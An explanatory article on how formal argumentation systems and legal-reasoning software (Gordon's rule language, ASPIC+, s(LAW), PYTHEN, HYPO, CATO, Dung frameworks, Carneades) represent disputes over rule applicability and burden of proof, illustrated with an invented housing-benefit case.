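`prior` is for rules that lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose another regulation protects families with small children:

```
(rule small-children
  (if (has-small-child ?t)
      (not (benefit-ends ?t))))

(rule ranking
  (prior small-children absence))
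```

The first of these rules supports the opposite result from the absence rule but leaves that rule applicable, and the second rule states which of the two takes priority. A ranking can also follow from a general principle, such as that a later enactment prevails over an earlier one, and the parties can argue about the ranking like anything else.

The software works out `applies` by itself. A rule applies to a statement when every premise of the argument from that rule holds, including the premises about exceptions and validity. Other rules can then depend on the result:

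```
(rule repayment
  (if (applies absence (benefit-ends ?t))
      (owes-repayment ?t)))
```

If Ms A defeats the absence rule, she also defeats the demand for repayment and doesn't need to write a second letter. But nobody can write a rule whose conclusion is that another rule does or does not apply. Anyone who wants to stop the absence rule has to dispute its conditions or validity, or use an exception, an assumption or an exclusion.

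### Gordon's critical questions

Gordon treats each legal rule as an argumentation scheme, which is a pattern for making presumptive arguments together with a list of questions that test them. The pattern has two premises. The first is that *r* is a legal rule with certain ordinary conditions and a certain conclusion, and the second is that each of those conditions is presumably true. It follows that the conclusion is presumably true, subject to four critical questions:

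| Critical question | Device that represents it | In the absence case |
|---|---|---|
| Does one of the rule's exceptions apply? | `unless` | Was any of the days a day of treatment? |
| Has one of its assumptions failed? | `assuming` | Did she hold the tenancy all year? |
| Is it a valid legal rule? | `valid` | Has the council repealed it? |
| Does another rule exclude it here? | `excluded` | Was her home uninhabitable? |

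Whoever writes a rule has to state its exceptions and assumptions, but the questions of validity and exclusion are covered automatically. Gordon's definition adds two hidden premises to every rule, an assumption that the rule is valid and an exception for cases in which another rule excludes it. A tenant who questions validity therefore makes the office defend it, while a tenant who relies on an exclusion has to bring evidence. None of these questions can be settled with `prior`, since a stronger opposing rule does not show that the absence rule is inapplicable. A tenant who disputes the number of days is attacking the absence rule's second premise.

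A designer or buyer can ask these questions about any rule in any system and check where a tenant's answer would go. The questions don't help with an exception that nobody has written. Mr B's answers are no, no, yes and no, so the rule applies to him unless an official is allowed to add to the file. There is also little evidence that the language works in practice. Gordon had a working prototype in 2007 and planned pilot applications, probably in tax law, but the paper contains no trial with officials or members of the public.

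### A reason to apply the rule

In Gordon's language, an office cannot hold that a rule is applicable and still decline to apply it. *Reason-Based Logic* allows this by adding steps between the 97 days and the end of the benefit. Suppose that all 97 days count. The reasoning then runs:

1. The rule is valid and its condition is satisfied, so the rule is either excluded or applicable.
2. If it is applicable, the 97 days are a reason *to apply the rule*.
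3. If the reasons for applying it outweigh the reasons against, the rule applies, and the 97 days become a reason *to end the benefit*.
4. If the reasons for ending the benefit outweigh the reasons against, the benefit ends.

In routine cases the extra steps cost no argument, because the logic has an axiom under which any reason outweighs an empty set of opposing reasons. They matter if, say, an official promised a tenant in writing not to enforce the rule this year. Such a promise is not an exception in the regulation, and it leaves the rule valid. It is a reason against applying the rule, which enters at step 3:

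Reason(written_promise, ¬applies(absence_rule, …))

The dots stand for the facts and the conclusion of the particular case. Somebody must then state whether the promise outweighs the reason on the other side. The logic does not determine this, so an official can use it to see exactly what she has to decide, but not how to decide it.

*Argumentation in legal reasoning* (Bench-Capon, Prakken and Sartor) uses the approach to reconstruct a Dutch case from 1990. A 37-year-old nurse married a wealthy 97-year-old woman he had been caring for, and killed her five weeks later. Dutch matrimonial law entitled him to a share of the estate because he had been her husband. The rule was valid and he met its conditions, but the court refused to apply it because the result would be manifestly unjust. In the reconstruction, the fact that he met the conditions is a reason to apply the rule, and the principle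 that nobody should profit from his own wrong is a stronger reason not to. The court did not explicitly state that principle, so its use here is an assumption of the reconstruction. The facts resemble those of *Riggs*, but the Dutch court said openly that it was declining to apply the statute, and step 3 represents that directly.

As with unlisted exceptions, an office should provide for this step only if some official has the power to take it.

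### Denying a rule's name

ASPIC+, a framework for building and comparing arguments on any subject, has one general way to attack a rule's applicability, called undercutting. *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* (Modgil and Prakken, 2013) distinguishes defeasible rules from strict rules, whose premises guarantee their conclusions. Only inferences that use defeasible rules can be undercut. In the paper's example, discovering that a witness has a reason to lie undercuts the inference from his report to the truth of what he reported.

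To represent such an attack, the author gives a defeasible rule a name that is also a statement in the language, meaning "this rule is applicable". Any argument for the negation of the name undercuts the arguments that use the rule. If 3 May was one of Ms A's days in the clinic, part of her case is:

*d*₁: Ms A was away on 3 May ⇒ 3 May counts

*d*₂: Ms A had treatment on 3 May ⇒ ¬*d*₁

*d*₃: more than 90 days count ⇒ the benefit ends

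*d*₄: the home was uninhabitable ⇒ ¬*d*₃

The double arrow marks a defeasible rule. The second line attacks the step in the first, and the fourth attacks the step in the third.

How an author classifies an attack can decide who wins. Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026), in *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, who apply ASPIC+ to moral choices by machines in shared homes, set out the difference. An attack on a premise or a conclusion fails if the attacking argument ranks below what it attacks, but an undercutting attack succeeds whatever the ranking. Suppose that the office ranks arguments from the regulation above arguments from a tenant's own papers. If an official enters Ms A's complaint as "the benefit should continue", the regulation beats it. If the official enters it as "the counting rule is not applicable to these 12 days", the ranking does not protect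 the office's argument. The office must attack her argument instead, for example by disputing that she was in the clinic. (The ranking can matter again there, since that is an attack on a premise.)

The author also chooses which rules can be attacked. If the absence rule is strict, a tenant can dispute only its premises. Even a defeasible rule may have no name, which Modgil and Prakken deliberately allow so that an author can protect some steps from undercutting. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise that a system uses ASPIC+ even if no tenant can argue in it that the absence rule doesn't apply. A buyer should ask for a list of the rules with their names, and for the reason any rule has no name.

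Some theorists think undercutting is unnecessary. They would make every rule strict, add a premise that the situation is normal, and let people attack that premise. Holton's "That's it" works in much the same way. Modgil and Prakken answer that, according to some researchers, translating rules this way can have counterintuitive results. They add that jumping to a conclusion and later giving it up is closer to how people reason. The choice hardly matters for Ms A as long as the justification includes the extra premise.

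Rules can also go without names. *On Resolving Conflicts Between Arguments* (Roos, 2022) allows a rule's conclusion to be the negation of another rule, written out in full. For example, an object that looks red is presumably red, but a second rule blocks this inference for objects under a red light. Repeating the whole rule is convenient in a small system, but it makes amendments harder. If the council raises the limit from 90 days to 100, every exclusion that repeats the old rule has to change as well. *Reason-Based Logic* has the same drawback, since it identifies a rule by its condition and conclusion.

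### Two current tools

Arias, Moreno-Rebato and colleagues (2023) built s(LAW) to apply legislation that contains vague terms and leaves some choices to officials. They tried it on the admission rules for publicly funded secondary schools in Madrid, with six sample students. It belongs to the same family as Prolog, but it can return several alternative answers, each with its own assumptions. The absence rule in its notation, where ":-" means "if", would be:

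```
benefit_ends(T) :- over_90_days(T), not exception(T).
exception(T) :- home_uninhabitable(T).
```

The software prints its justifications as indented English sentences. It lists "there is no evidence that an exception applies" among the reasons the first student may have a place. That wording is more accurate than a plain "not", because an exception could apply without the school knowing about it.

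The way s(LAW) handles missing facts is more useful to Ms A. An author can enter a fact as true or false, or leave it open, in which case the software tries both possibilities. For the fourth student, nobody has recorded whether the family receives a certain income benefit or whether the student has the required English certificate. When asked whether the student gets a place, the software returns yes, on the assumption that both are true. When asked whether the student can be refused, it also returns yes, on the assumption that the family does not receive the benefit.

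The third student's place depends on a "force majeure" clause that the regulations do not define, and the printout lists force majeure as an assumption made by the software. When the researchers rule out that assumption, the student has no place. If the housing software worked this way, its result for Ms A would be "the benefit ends, assuming that none of the days was treatment", which ought to prompt an official to ask her whether any were.

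s(LAW) does not give its rules names. When a school in the example favours a particular ethnic group, the software rejects the criterion as unlawful racial discrimination, but only because the researchers wrote a test for lawfulness into that rule. An author who wants tenants to be able to contest validity has to add a similar test to every rule by hand.

Nguyen and Satoh (2026), in *PYTHEN*, aim at programmers who know the common language Python but no formal logic. A rule is a short record:

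```
{"p": "benefit_ends",
 "op": "ALL",
 "conditions": ["absent_over_90_days"],
 "exceptions": ["home_uninhabitable"]}
```

"ALL" means every condition must hold, and the alternative, "ANY", means one is enough. The software checks the exceptions first. If it can derive one, it rejects the conclusion and stops. Otherwise it checks the conditions. It treats a statement as false if the statement is not among the facts and no rule can establish it, so an empty field again counts against the tenant.

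The exceptions at least appear next to the conclusion they defeat, and a housing officer could probably read this record without training. Nguyen and Satoh argue that the format is accessible by comparing its syntax with that of an older Prolog-based system, but they report no trial with users. They also propose that language models could translate legal texts into it.

PYTHEN has two relevant limits. The entry `"p"` names the conclusion, not the rule, so other rules cannot refer to this rule directly. An author can work around this by listing a statement such as `absence_rule_repealed` among the exceptions, but has to remember to do it for each rule. The facts are also plain strings, so the office would have to count the days in ordinary code before the rule runs. The record of reasoning would then begin with `absent_over_90_days` and omit Ms A's 12 days in the clinic.

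### Choosing among the approaches

| Approach | Complaints about applicability it can express | What the author must write | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain conditional with "not" | A condition fails, or an exception listed in the rule holds | One "if" rule with every exception inside it | Unknown facts count as "no", and each new exception means editing the rule |
| Gordon's 2007 language | A condition or assumption fails, an exception holds, the rule is invalid, or another rule excludes it | A name for each rule, marked exceptions and assumptions, and rules about rules | Someone has to translate each complaint into the notation |
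| *Reason-Based Logic* | A condition fails, the rule is invalid or excluded, or there are reasons against applying it | Reasons, and statements of which ones outweigh which | People must supply the weighing, and an amended rule needs new references |
| ASPIC+ | Any ground for denying that a named rule is applicable | Names, and a choice between strict and defeasible for each rule | Legal categories such as validity are left to the author, and unnamed rules are immune |
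| s(LAW) | A condition fails, an exception holds, or an assumption about an open fact is wrong | Logic rules, and a sentence pattern for each statement to be printed | Each open fact can double the number of answers, and rules have no names |
| PYTHEN | A condition fails, or a listed exception holds | A short record for each conclusion | Unknown facts count as false, and counting happens outside the rules |

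The housing office could use Gordon's devices to represent all of Ms A's and Mr B's complaints about applicability. It would need *Reason-Based Logic* only for something like the written promise. It doesn't need Gordon's notation, because a database with a named entry for each rule and separate entries for its exceptions, assumptions and exclusions records the same distinctions.

The notation would in any case be unsuitable for tenants. Bench-Capon and colleagues note that users of the Pleadings Game had to enter their arguments in a complicated logical syntax, and that the trade-off between ease of use and what a system can process is still difficult. Ms A will write an ordinary letter. An official then has to decide which item in the file it attacks, and as the ranking example shows, that decision can affect whether she wins.

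### Encoding faults and their symptoms

A rule can contain all the right devices and still be wrong. Sergot and colleagues found an example in the Nationality Act, which presumes that an abandoned newborn found in the UK was born there to a qualifying parent, "unless the contrary is shown". The obvious encoding is that the child is a citizen if it is *not* the case that the child was *not* born to a qualifying parent. Suppose that the software treats each "not" as failure to prove. When the parents are unknown, it cannot prove that either of them qualifies, so it infers that the child was not born to a qualifying parent and refuses citizenship, even though the presumption was meant to protect such children.

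Their repair requires a person to establish the inner "not". The contrary is shown only if someone has identified both the father and the mother and neither qualifies. In housing, if the regulation presumed that a stay in a clinic is treatment unless the office shows otherwise, an encoding with the same mistake would deny the exception to exactly those tenants whose clinic records are missing.

Another mistake is to attach an exception to a result when it applies to only one ground for that result. Suppose the benefit can also end because a tenant's income is too high, and a programmer puts both grounds into a single PYTHEN record with "ANY", so that the list of exceptions covers both. A tenant with a high income whose home was uninhabitable then keeps the benefit, because the software finds the exception first and never checks the income. The programmer can fix this by giving each ground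 its own record and exceptions, and adding a third record that ends the benefit if either ground holds. In Gordon's language, an author makes the same mistake by writing that an uninhabitable home means the benefit does *not* end, when the regulation only excludes the absence rule.

If two rules exclude each other, *Reason-Based Logic* yields two acceptable sets of conclusions, and for some sets of rules it yields none. The logic does not prevent such rules, so whoever writes the rules has to avoid them.

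Officials and testers usually notice the symptom before anyone finds the fault:

| Symptom | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Letters state that no exception applies to tenants whom nobody asked | An empty field counts as "no" |
| One night in hospital excuses 200 days at the beach, or 12 days in a clinic make no difference | The exception attaches to the tenant instead of the day |
| Tenants with uninhabitable homes also escape the income limit | The exclusion blocks the result instead of one rule |
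| An exclusion stops working just after the council amends the limit | The exclusion still refers to the old version of the rule |
| The same facts give two answers, or none | Two rules exclude each other, or a rule excludes itself |
| Recorded absences bunch just below 90 days after complaints | The rule is strict or has no name, so officials change the facts |

The last symptom is easy to mistake for dishonesty. An official who accepts Ms A's argument but has nowhere to record it may type 85 into the absence field. Ms A gets her benefit back, but her record now contains a false number, and the next tenant who spends 12 days in a clinic will get the same letter.

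## Arguing whether the facts fall under the rule's words

Gordon's counting rule leaves out any day on which the tenant had treatment, but the software can't apply it until somebody decides whether a day in a rehabilitation clinic is a day of treatment. Better notation doesn't help with that decision. In *Statutory Interpretation as Argumentation*, Walton, Sartor and Macagno (2018) treat interpretation as the step from a legal text to a rule, and classifying the individual case under that rule as the next step. Ms A's complaint involves both steps, because she interprets "the absence" as each day away and classifies her stay as "medical treatment".

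Most disputes about applicability are probably about words in this way. One document can usually settle whether the council has repealed the rule or whether Ms A was away for 97 days, but not whether her stay was medical treatment, because she and the office may agree on everything that happened in the clinic and still disagree about what the term covers. *Before and after Dung*, a survey of argumentation in AI and law, gives the open texture of legal terms as one reason the field needs arguments.

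Bench-Capon and colleagues describe an early program by Anne Gardner that looked for questions about such terms in American contract law. In a simplified version of her example, a buyer answers an offer of salt with "I accept your offer" but adds that he will pay 30 days after delivery, although the seller wanted cash. One rule about the word "acceptance" covers this reply, but another excludes it because the terms differ. Gardner's program treated a question as hard if its rules gave conflicting answers or if no rule connected the facts to the legal term. It resolved some hard questions by preferring rules taken from decided cases and left the others to the user. A housing office could use the same check to decide which files an official needs to review.

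### Two readings of "the absence"

The two questions in Ms A's case combine as follows:

| | "The absence" means each day away | "The absence" means all the days together |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic stay was medical treatment | 97 − 12 = 85, so the benefit continues | 97 days count, so the benefit ends |
| The clinic stay was not medical treatment | 97 days count, so the benefit ends | 97 days count, so the benefit ends |

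The facts are the same in all four cells. If the stay was treatment, the two readings give opposite results. Ms A has to win on both questions. If she sends ten pages of medical evidence but doesn't mention the count, the office can accept every page and still stop her benefit. She can avoid this only if the letter tells her there are two questions.

The choice of reading makes no difference for many tenants. Someone who was away for 104 days, 12 of them in treatment, is over the limit at 92 even on the generous reading. Someone who spent all 97 days in hospital keeps the benefit on either reading. In *An argumentation framework for contested cases of statutory interpretation* (Walton, Sartor and Macagno, 2016), a conclusion counts as justified if every defensible interpretation leads to it. Its example comes from a British dispute over whether an unfairly dismissed employee can recover only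 financial "loss" or also compensation for distress. An employee who has lost 100 euros and suffered no distress has the same loss on both readings, so nobody needs to choose between them to decide his case.

The office's software can apply both readings to every tenant. The results differ only for tenants who were away for more than 90 days, spent some but not all of that time in treatment, and were away for 90 days or fewer not counting treatment. The letters to these tenants must state which reading the office used.

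### Citing, distinguishing and rebutting

Past decisions are one source of arguments about "medical treatment". The model for arguing from them by computer is HYPO, which Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley built in the 1980s for American trade secrets law. HYPO compares cases on dimensions, which are legally relevant aspects that run from one side's best position to the other's. One dimension, for example, ranks a company's security measures in eight steps from minimal to strict. Dimensions are needed because comparing the bare facts of two cases is not enough. Bench-Capon's *HYPO'S Legacy* shows this with a line of cases in which a scaffold, an elevator, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn all counted as similar to a car because each was dangerous without looking it.

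CATO, which Ashley later built with Vincent Aleven to teach law students, replaces dimensions with factors. A factor is a typical pattern of facts that is either present or absent and always favours the same side. Factors are simpler, so the following invented decisions about clinic stays use them:

| Tenant | Factors favouring the tenant | Factors favouring the office | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
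| Mr C | referral, therapy | leisure, weekends | Treatment |
| Ms D | therapy | weekends, paid | Not treatment |
| Mr E | referral | leisure | Not treatment |
| Ms F | referral, therapy, surgery | paid | Treatment |
| Ms A | referral, therapy | weekends, paid | Open |

"Referral" means a doctor sent the tenant to the clinic, "therapy" means medical staff treated her every day, and "surgery" means the stay followed an operation. "Leisure" means much of the programme was recreation, "weekends" means she was free to leave at weekends, and "paid" means she paid for the stay herself.

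A HYPO argument has three steps. First, Ms A cites the most similar case that went her way. HYPO ranks one case above another only if the first has everything in common with the new case that the second does, and something more. Mr C's case shares the referral, the therapy and the free weekends with hers, while Ms F's shares the referral, the therapy and the payment. Neither outranks the other, so Ms A can cite either, and she chooses Mr C's.

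The office then responds that Mr C's case is different because he did not pay for his stay. It also cites a counterexample, Ms D, who lost even though she had therapy, free weekends and a bill of her own. Not every difference helps the office. Mr C's programme was largely leisure and Ms A's was not, which makes her case stronger than his.

In the third step, Ms A answers that Ms D had no referral. She adds that Ms F paid for herself and still won, so paying does not rule out winning.

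CATO adds ways to argue about how much a difference matters by grouping its factors under more abstract ones. For example, deceiving a company and bribing its employee both count as questionable means of getting its secrets. If the defendant in the old case used deception and the one in the new case used bribery, the plaintiff can downplay the difference by saying that both used questionable means. Suppose the office objects that Ms F, unlike Ms A, had just had an operation. Ms A can reply that her doctor's referral also shows a medical need. The office can emphasise a difference in the same way, by arguing that paying for the stay made it a matter of choice. HYPO and CATO both produce the arguments and leave the user to judge them.

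### When a past decision settles the new case

Sometimes the factors leave nothing to argue about. Under the a fortiori test, a past decision settles a new case that is at least as strong for the side that won. With *W* for the factors favouring that side and *L* for those favouring the other, the test is:

*W*(past) ⊆ *W*(new) and *L*(new) ⊆ *L*(past)

The sign ⊆ means "is contained in". The new case must have every factor that helped the winner of the earlier case, and no factor against the winner that the earlier case lacked. Bench-Capon reports that the logician John Horty defended this account of precedent against the legal scholar Larry Alexander, who thought past cases bind through the rules they lay down.

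None of the four decisions settles Ms A's case. Mr C's fails the test because he did not pay, and Ms F's because Ms A had no operation and was free at weekends. Ms D's decision for the office fails because Ms A has a referral, and Mr E's because he had a leisure programme and no therapy. But a single document can change this:

| New evidence | Ms A's factors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | referral, therapy / weekends, paid | No past decision settles it |
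| A receipt shows that her insurer repaid her | referral, therapy / weekends | Mr C's case settles it: treatment |
| The doctor wrote the referral after the stay | therapy / weekends, paid | Ms D's case settles it: not treatment |

If a justification included these comparisons, Ms A would know to look for the receipt, and the office would know to check the date of the referral.

Past decisions usually leave most cases open. Six factors, three for each side, allow 64 combinations, and these four decisions settle 20 of them. CATO has 26 factors, which allow more than 67 million combinations. The test also assumes that adding a factor for one side always strengthens that side's case, which Bench-Capon notes may not be true in general. Whether earlier decisions bind a housing office is a legal question. If they don't, Ms A can still use them to ask why the office is treating her worse than Mr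 C.

Horty later allowed precedents to apply to more cases. The winning side may have had more factors than it needed, so a decision can establish that only some of them were enough to outweigh the other side's factors. If the official in Mr C's case held that daily therapy alone outweighed the leisure and the free weekends, a later tenant with therapy but no referral can rely on the decision, as long as nothing else counts against her. Horty does not specify how to identify the factors that mattered. An office can avoid having to guess later if its officials record the reason when they decide.

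### Arguing about one condition of a statute

HYPO and CATO compare whole cases, but the housing office's regulation has several separate conditions. CABARET, by Rissland and David Skalak, fits that situation better. It dealt with the American tax deduction for using part of a home as an office. Its top layer consists of rules taken from the statute, and HYPO-style arguments from cases address whether each condition of a rule is met. One side cites a case in which the condition was met on similar facts, and the other distinguishes that case or cites one in which the condition was not met. CABARET also has moves modelled on what lawyers do, including the make-weight, an argument that adds a little support without being decisive.

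Each argument concerns one condition, so a difference between cases matters only if it bears on that condition. The office cannot distinguish Mr C's case by pointing out that he was away for 140 days, because the length of his absence doesn't affect whether his clinic provided medical treatment.

Bench-Capon and Henderson, in *Modelling Case Law Dynamics with Dialogue Moves*, give a fuller list of moves and try them on an invented welfare benefit for people whom society does not expect to work. The first rule pays the benefit to any "child", a word whose upper age limit might be 16 or 19. When a 17-year-old college student claims, the opponent argues that the rule does not apply because childhood ends at the age of consent. The student proposes the school-leaving age instead, since that is when people expect someone to work. He wins, and the rule now refers to that age. In an earlier case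 about a 12-year-old, the opponent tried to narrow "child" to "infant" and lost because the change was too large. Other moves broaden a term or propose an exception.

For most of these moves, a party has to name a social value that the change would serve. The other side can deny that the change would serve that value, or name a more important one. If the housing office wants to narrow "medical treatment" to treatment in a hospital, it might say that hospital records are easy to check. Ms A could answer that the exception is meant to protect people who are too ill to be at home, and that hospitals send many of them to clinics.

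### Arguments from the text and its purpose

None of the four decisions helps with the other question, whether "the absence" means each day or the whole period. When there is no precedent, lawyers argue from the text, its purpose and its surroundings. Walton and colleagues start from eleven types of interpretive argument that the legal theorists Neil MacCormick and Robert Summers identified, and put them into a common form. Ms A's argument from purpose would be:

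1. If reading an expression in a certain way fits the purpose of the provision, the expression should have that reading.
2. Reading "the absence" as "each day away" fits the purpose of the exception.
3. So "the absence" should have that reading.

The first premise is the general canon of interpretation, and the second applies it to this text. The second needs support of its own, for example a council report explaining that the exception exists because patients cannot simply come home. That was as true of Ms A on each of her 12 days as of someone who spent the whole year in hospital. Walton and colleagues write the conclusion as a statement about the best interpretation of the expression:

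BestInt("the absence", absence rule) ≡ EachDayAway

The sign ≡ means that the two concepts are equivalent. A strict rule then links the concept to the individual case: if this is the best interpretation, each day Ms A spent away is an "absence" in the rule's sense, and the exception can apply to each day in the clinic separately.

The office can dispute the second premise of this argument by saying that the absence rule is meant to free homes that stand empty, and that Ms A's flat stood empty for 97 days, whatever the reason. It can also rebut the conclusion with an argument from ordinary meaning, because "the absence" is singular and seems to refer to the total mentioned just before it in the rule. Ms A might undercut that argument by showing that housing regulations use "absence" as a technical term, which would make its everyday meaning irrelevant. She might also argue from absurdity,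 since on the office's reading a tenant who spends 90 days in hospital and one day at her sister's loses the benefit, while a tenant who spends all 91 days in hospital keeps it.

Consistency with other provisions can support either side. Suppose another section of the same regulation disregards "each day" a tenant spends in prison awaiting trial. Ms A can say that the council evidently counts by the day and that the two sections should work alike. The office can say that the council knew how to write "each day" and chose not to here.

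Walton and colleagues also allow someone to argue that a term includes or excludes some class of things without fully defining it. Ms A has to show only that "medical treatment" includes stays like hers, and the office could answer that it excludes stays at a spa.

They suggest three critical questions for any interpretive argument: what other readings are there, why reject them, and why think them as good or better? An office could answer the first two in its letter. For example, if it wrote "We considered counting each day separately and rejected this because the rule refers to 'the absence'", Ms A would have a specific reason to dispute.

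### Past cases in plain text

Somebody has to code every past case by hand before a factor-based system can use it, and a new case may depend on a factor that nobody coded. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues, 2025) presents a system, AAM-CBR, that avoids this by leaving the past cases as ordinary text. It still takes the new case as a list of factors, and it attaches a language model to each past case. The model first checks whether the past case contains any factor that isn't on the list. If it doesn't, the model picks out the listed factors that occur in it. A conventional program then works out the result, starting from a default outcome. A past case with the opposite outcome can override the default, and a more specific past case can override that one in turn.

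The researchers tested AAM-CBR on credit card applications with ten possible factors, such as insufficient income or a long employment history. A language model wrote the applicants' stories, and the researchers assigned past outcomes largely at random. Each of 50 test sets had ten past cases and five new ones, with six to ten factors each. For comparison, the researchers also put all the cases into a single prompt, with or without instructions on how to argue from them. An answer was correct if it matched what the conventional program would produce from perfectly coded cases, so the test did not measure whether the credit decisions were sensible. With GPT-4o as the model and rejection as the default, the shares of correct answers included:

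| | 6 factors | 8 factors | 10 factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAM-CBR | 24% | 74% | 98% |
| Single prompt, no instructions | 54% | 46% | 18% |
| Single prompt with instructions | 64% | 52% | 28% |

Fungwacharakorn and colleagues conclude that combining language models with symbolic reasoning matters more as the number of factors grows. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks. A new case with all ten factors covers every possible past case, so the right answer to the model's first question is always yes. A new case with six factors covers only about one past case in 16, and the researchers found that the models tended to answer yes too often. AAM-CBR therefore did best when its hardest step was trivial. The two models they used, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, are also well behind current models, which may read the cases more reliably.

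The method also ignores which side a factor favours, and a better model would not fix this. Among the four clinic decisions, Ms A's list covers only Ms D's, because each of the others has a factor that Ms A lacks. Ms D lost, so Ms A loses too, whichever outcome is the default. Ms A's referral makes no difference, although it distinguishes her from Ms D under HYPO and the a fortiori test.

The design keeps past cases private, since a model attached to an irrelevant case discloses nothing about it. This is valuable when the cases contain other tenants' medical histories. But Ms A cannot argue that her case differs from one she isn't allowed to see. The office would have to give her at least the factors and the reason for each decision it relies on, without the name.

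### Who chooses the factors

Before anyone compares Ms A with Mr C, somebody has decided that paying for a clinic counts against a tenant, and whether nine sessions in 12 days amount to daily therapy. Critics can fairly say that these choices settle much of the case before the argument begins. Bench-Capon makes this point about CATO, in which only the analyst sees the facts. The analyst also decides where a dimension stops favouring one side and starts favouring the other, whereas in HYPO that could be part of the argument.

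Issue-Based Prediction, a successor to CATO by Stefanie Brüninghaus and Ashley, correctly predicted the outcomes of about 92% of trade secrets cases when people assigned the factors. When a companion program assigned them from written summaries, accuracy was much closer to 70%. The difference shows that a good method of comparison cannot make up for wrong factors, though it doesn't show that the human analysts were biased.

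Defenders of factors can reply that assigning a factor is a step in the argument like any other, which people can contest if the system records it. Bench-Capon and Henderson store the facts of each case and derive the factors from them by simple rules, some of which have a disputed upper and lower limit, as "child" does. The same method would let Ms A argue that nine sessions in 12 days are enough. Taking the factors as given did little harm in CATO, because it was built to teach students to compare cases whose factors they already had. An office that decides on people's benefits can't justify hiding the facts on that ground.

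The reply works less well when a factor favours the wrong side. Suppose Ms A paid for the clinic because the public health service had a five-month waiting list. Her payment suggests that she needed treatment urgently, but a factor that always favours the office cannot express this. An official would have to split it in two, one for tenants who paid for comfort and one for those who paid to avoid a delay, and decide which side each favours. Bench-Capon and Henderson accept that although a program can find possible changes to a rule, judging whether a change makes sense takes an understanding of the subject. The official can make that judgement only if Ms A knows that the factor counted against her. The office could tell her in one sentence of its letter: "We treated your stay as your own choice because you paid the clinic's bill yourself."

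## Deciding which argument prevails

Once Ms A and the office have exchanged arguments about the clinic, somebody has to work out whether her benefit ends. To keep the example small, assume that she has won the dispute over "the absence", so each day of treatment drops out of the count, and that the office no longer objects to her having paid the bill herself. That leaves four arguments (the italic letters name arguments, not tenants):

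- *A*: She was away for 97 days, so the absence rule applies and the benefit ends.
- *B*: Twelve of those days were medical treatment, so the rule does not apply.
- *C*: No doctor ordered the clinic stay, so it was not medical treatment.
- *D*: Here is the doctor's referral letter.

Each argument attacks the one before it. *B* is an undercutting attack.

### Computing the accepted arguments

An argumentation framework is a set of arguments and the attacks among them. In 1995, the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung showed how to compute which arguments are accepted from the attacks alone, ignoring their content. His most cautious method accepts a set of arguments called the grounded extension. The method relies on defence. A set of arguments *S* defends an argument if *S* attacks all of that argument's attackers.

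*F*(*S*) = all the arguments that *S* defends

The program starts with *S* empty, replaces *S* with *F*(*S*), and repeats this until *S* stops changing. An unattacked argument needs no defence, so it joins *S* at the first step.

| Step | Without the letter | With the letter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accept *C*, which nothing attacks | Accept *D*, which nothing attacks |
| 2 | Accept *A*, because *C* attacks its only attacker, *B* | Accept *B*, because *D* attacks its only attacker, *C* |
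| 3 | No change: nothing attacks *C*, so *B* stays out | No change: no accepted argument attacks *B*, so *A* stays out |
| Grounded extension | {*A*, *C*} | {*B*, *D*} |
| Result | The benefit ends | The absence rule does not end the benefit |

Rotolo and Sartor count an outcome as justified when the grounded extension contains it. The steps used to compute the extension can also be part of the justification, since they show which attack defeated each rejected argument. If Ms A doesn't have the letter, she can see that she lost because of *C* and that a referral would answer it.

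The office can reply that the letter refers to a different clinic. If nobody answers that, *D* is defeated, *C* and *A* are accepted again, and the benefit ends. In a chain like this, whoever makes the last unanswered argument wins, so the method is only as fair as the procedure that decides when the exchange closes. The method also accepts any argument that nobody attacks, however bad, so it would accept an unchallenged *C* even if an official had made it up.

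The table assumes that *C* rests only on an empty referral field, which the letter corrects. Suppose instead that the clinic's booking record states that Ms A referred herself. Both sides now have evidence, and *C* and *D* attack each other. Every argument has an attacker, so the program accepts nothing at step 1 and the grounded extension is empty. The arguments can be sorted consistently in two ways, accepting either *B* and *D* or *A* and *C*. Sartor would therefore call all four "merely defensible", but the office still has to decide whether to pay Ms A.

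### Who has to produce evidence

The law deals with such ties through the burden of proof. Gordon, Prakken and Walton (2007), in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*, build it into the arguments themselves. Their model, which they also implemented as a program, has three types of premise, two of which correspond to "assuming" and "unless" in Gordon's rule language:

| Type of premise | When it holds | In the office's argument |
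|---|---|---|
| Ordinary premise | Only if the person making the argument supports it | Ms A was absent for 97 days |
| Assumption | Until someone questions it, and after that only with support | The absence rule is in force |
| Exception | Unless the other side establishes the exception | Some of the days were medical treatment |

The type of premise also matters within Ms A's own argument. Suppose that treatment counts only if a doctor ordered it, and an official writes "no doctor ordered this" without any evidence. If a doctor's order is an ordinary premise of Ms A's argument, she needed the letter from the start. If it is an assumption, she could leave the letter out at first but must produce it now that the official has questioned the order. If the lack of an order is an exception, the remark has no effect until the official supports it. The four-argument chain does not show this choice,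 because whoever drew it had already decided that *C* was strong enough to count as an attack.

Gordon and colleagues suggest placing the burden on the party with better access to the evidence. Ms A can ask her doctor for a copy of the letter, while the office may have no right to see her medical records, so it is reasonable to make her produce it. The office could more easily show that a clinic had lost its licence. In *Foundations of Argumentation Technology*, Gordon calls the allocation a policy issue that depends on a community's values and on the risks, costs and benefits. A programmer who makes every missing fact count against the tenant is therefore making a policy decision, possibly without noticing.

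### How much proof is enough

Lawyers distinguish two burdens. The burden of production requires a party to bring enough evidence to put a point in issue. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the evidence is still inconclusive at the end. The standard of proof sets how convincing the evidence must be.

Gordon and colleagues define three standards and derive a fourth by reversing one of them. The table applies all four to the statement that a doctor ordered Ms A's stay. The referral letter supports the statement, and the booking record counts against it. If the statement meets the standard being applied, her exception succeeds.

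| Standard | What it requires | Neither is stronger | The letter is stronger | The booking record is stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scintilla of evidence | One argument for the statement whose premises hold | Met | Met | Met |
| Best argument | An argument for it that outranks every argument against it | Not met | Met | Not met |
| Dialectical validity | An argument for it, and none against it whose premises hold | Not met | Not met | Not met |
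| Best argument, with the burden on the office | No argument against it that outranks the best one for it | Met | Met | Not met |

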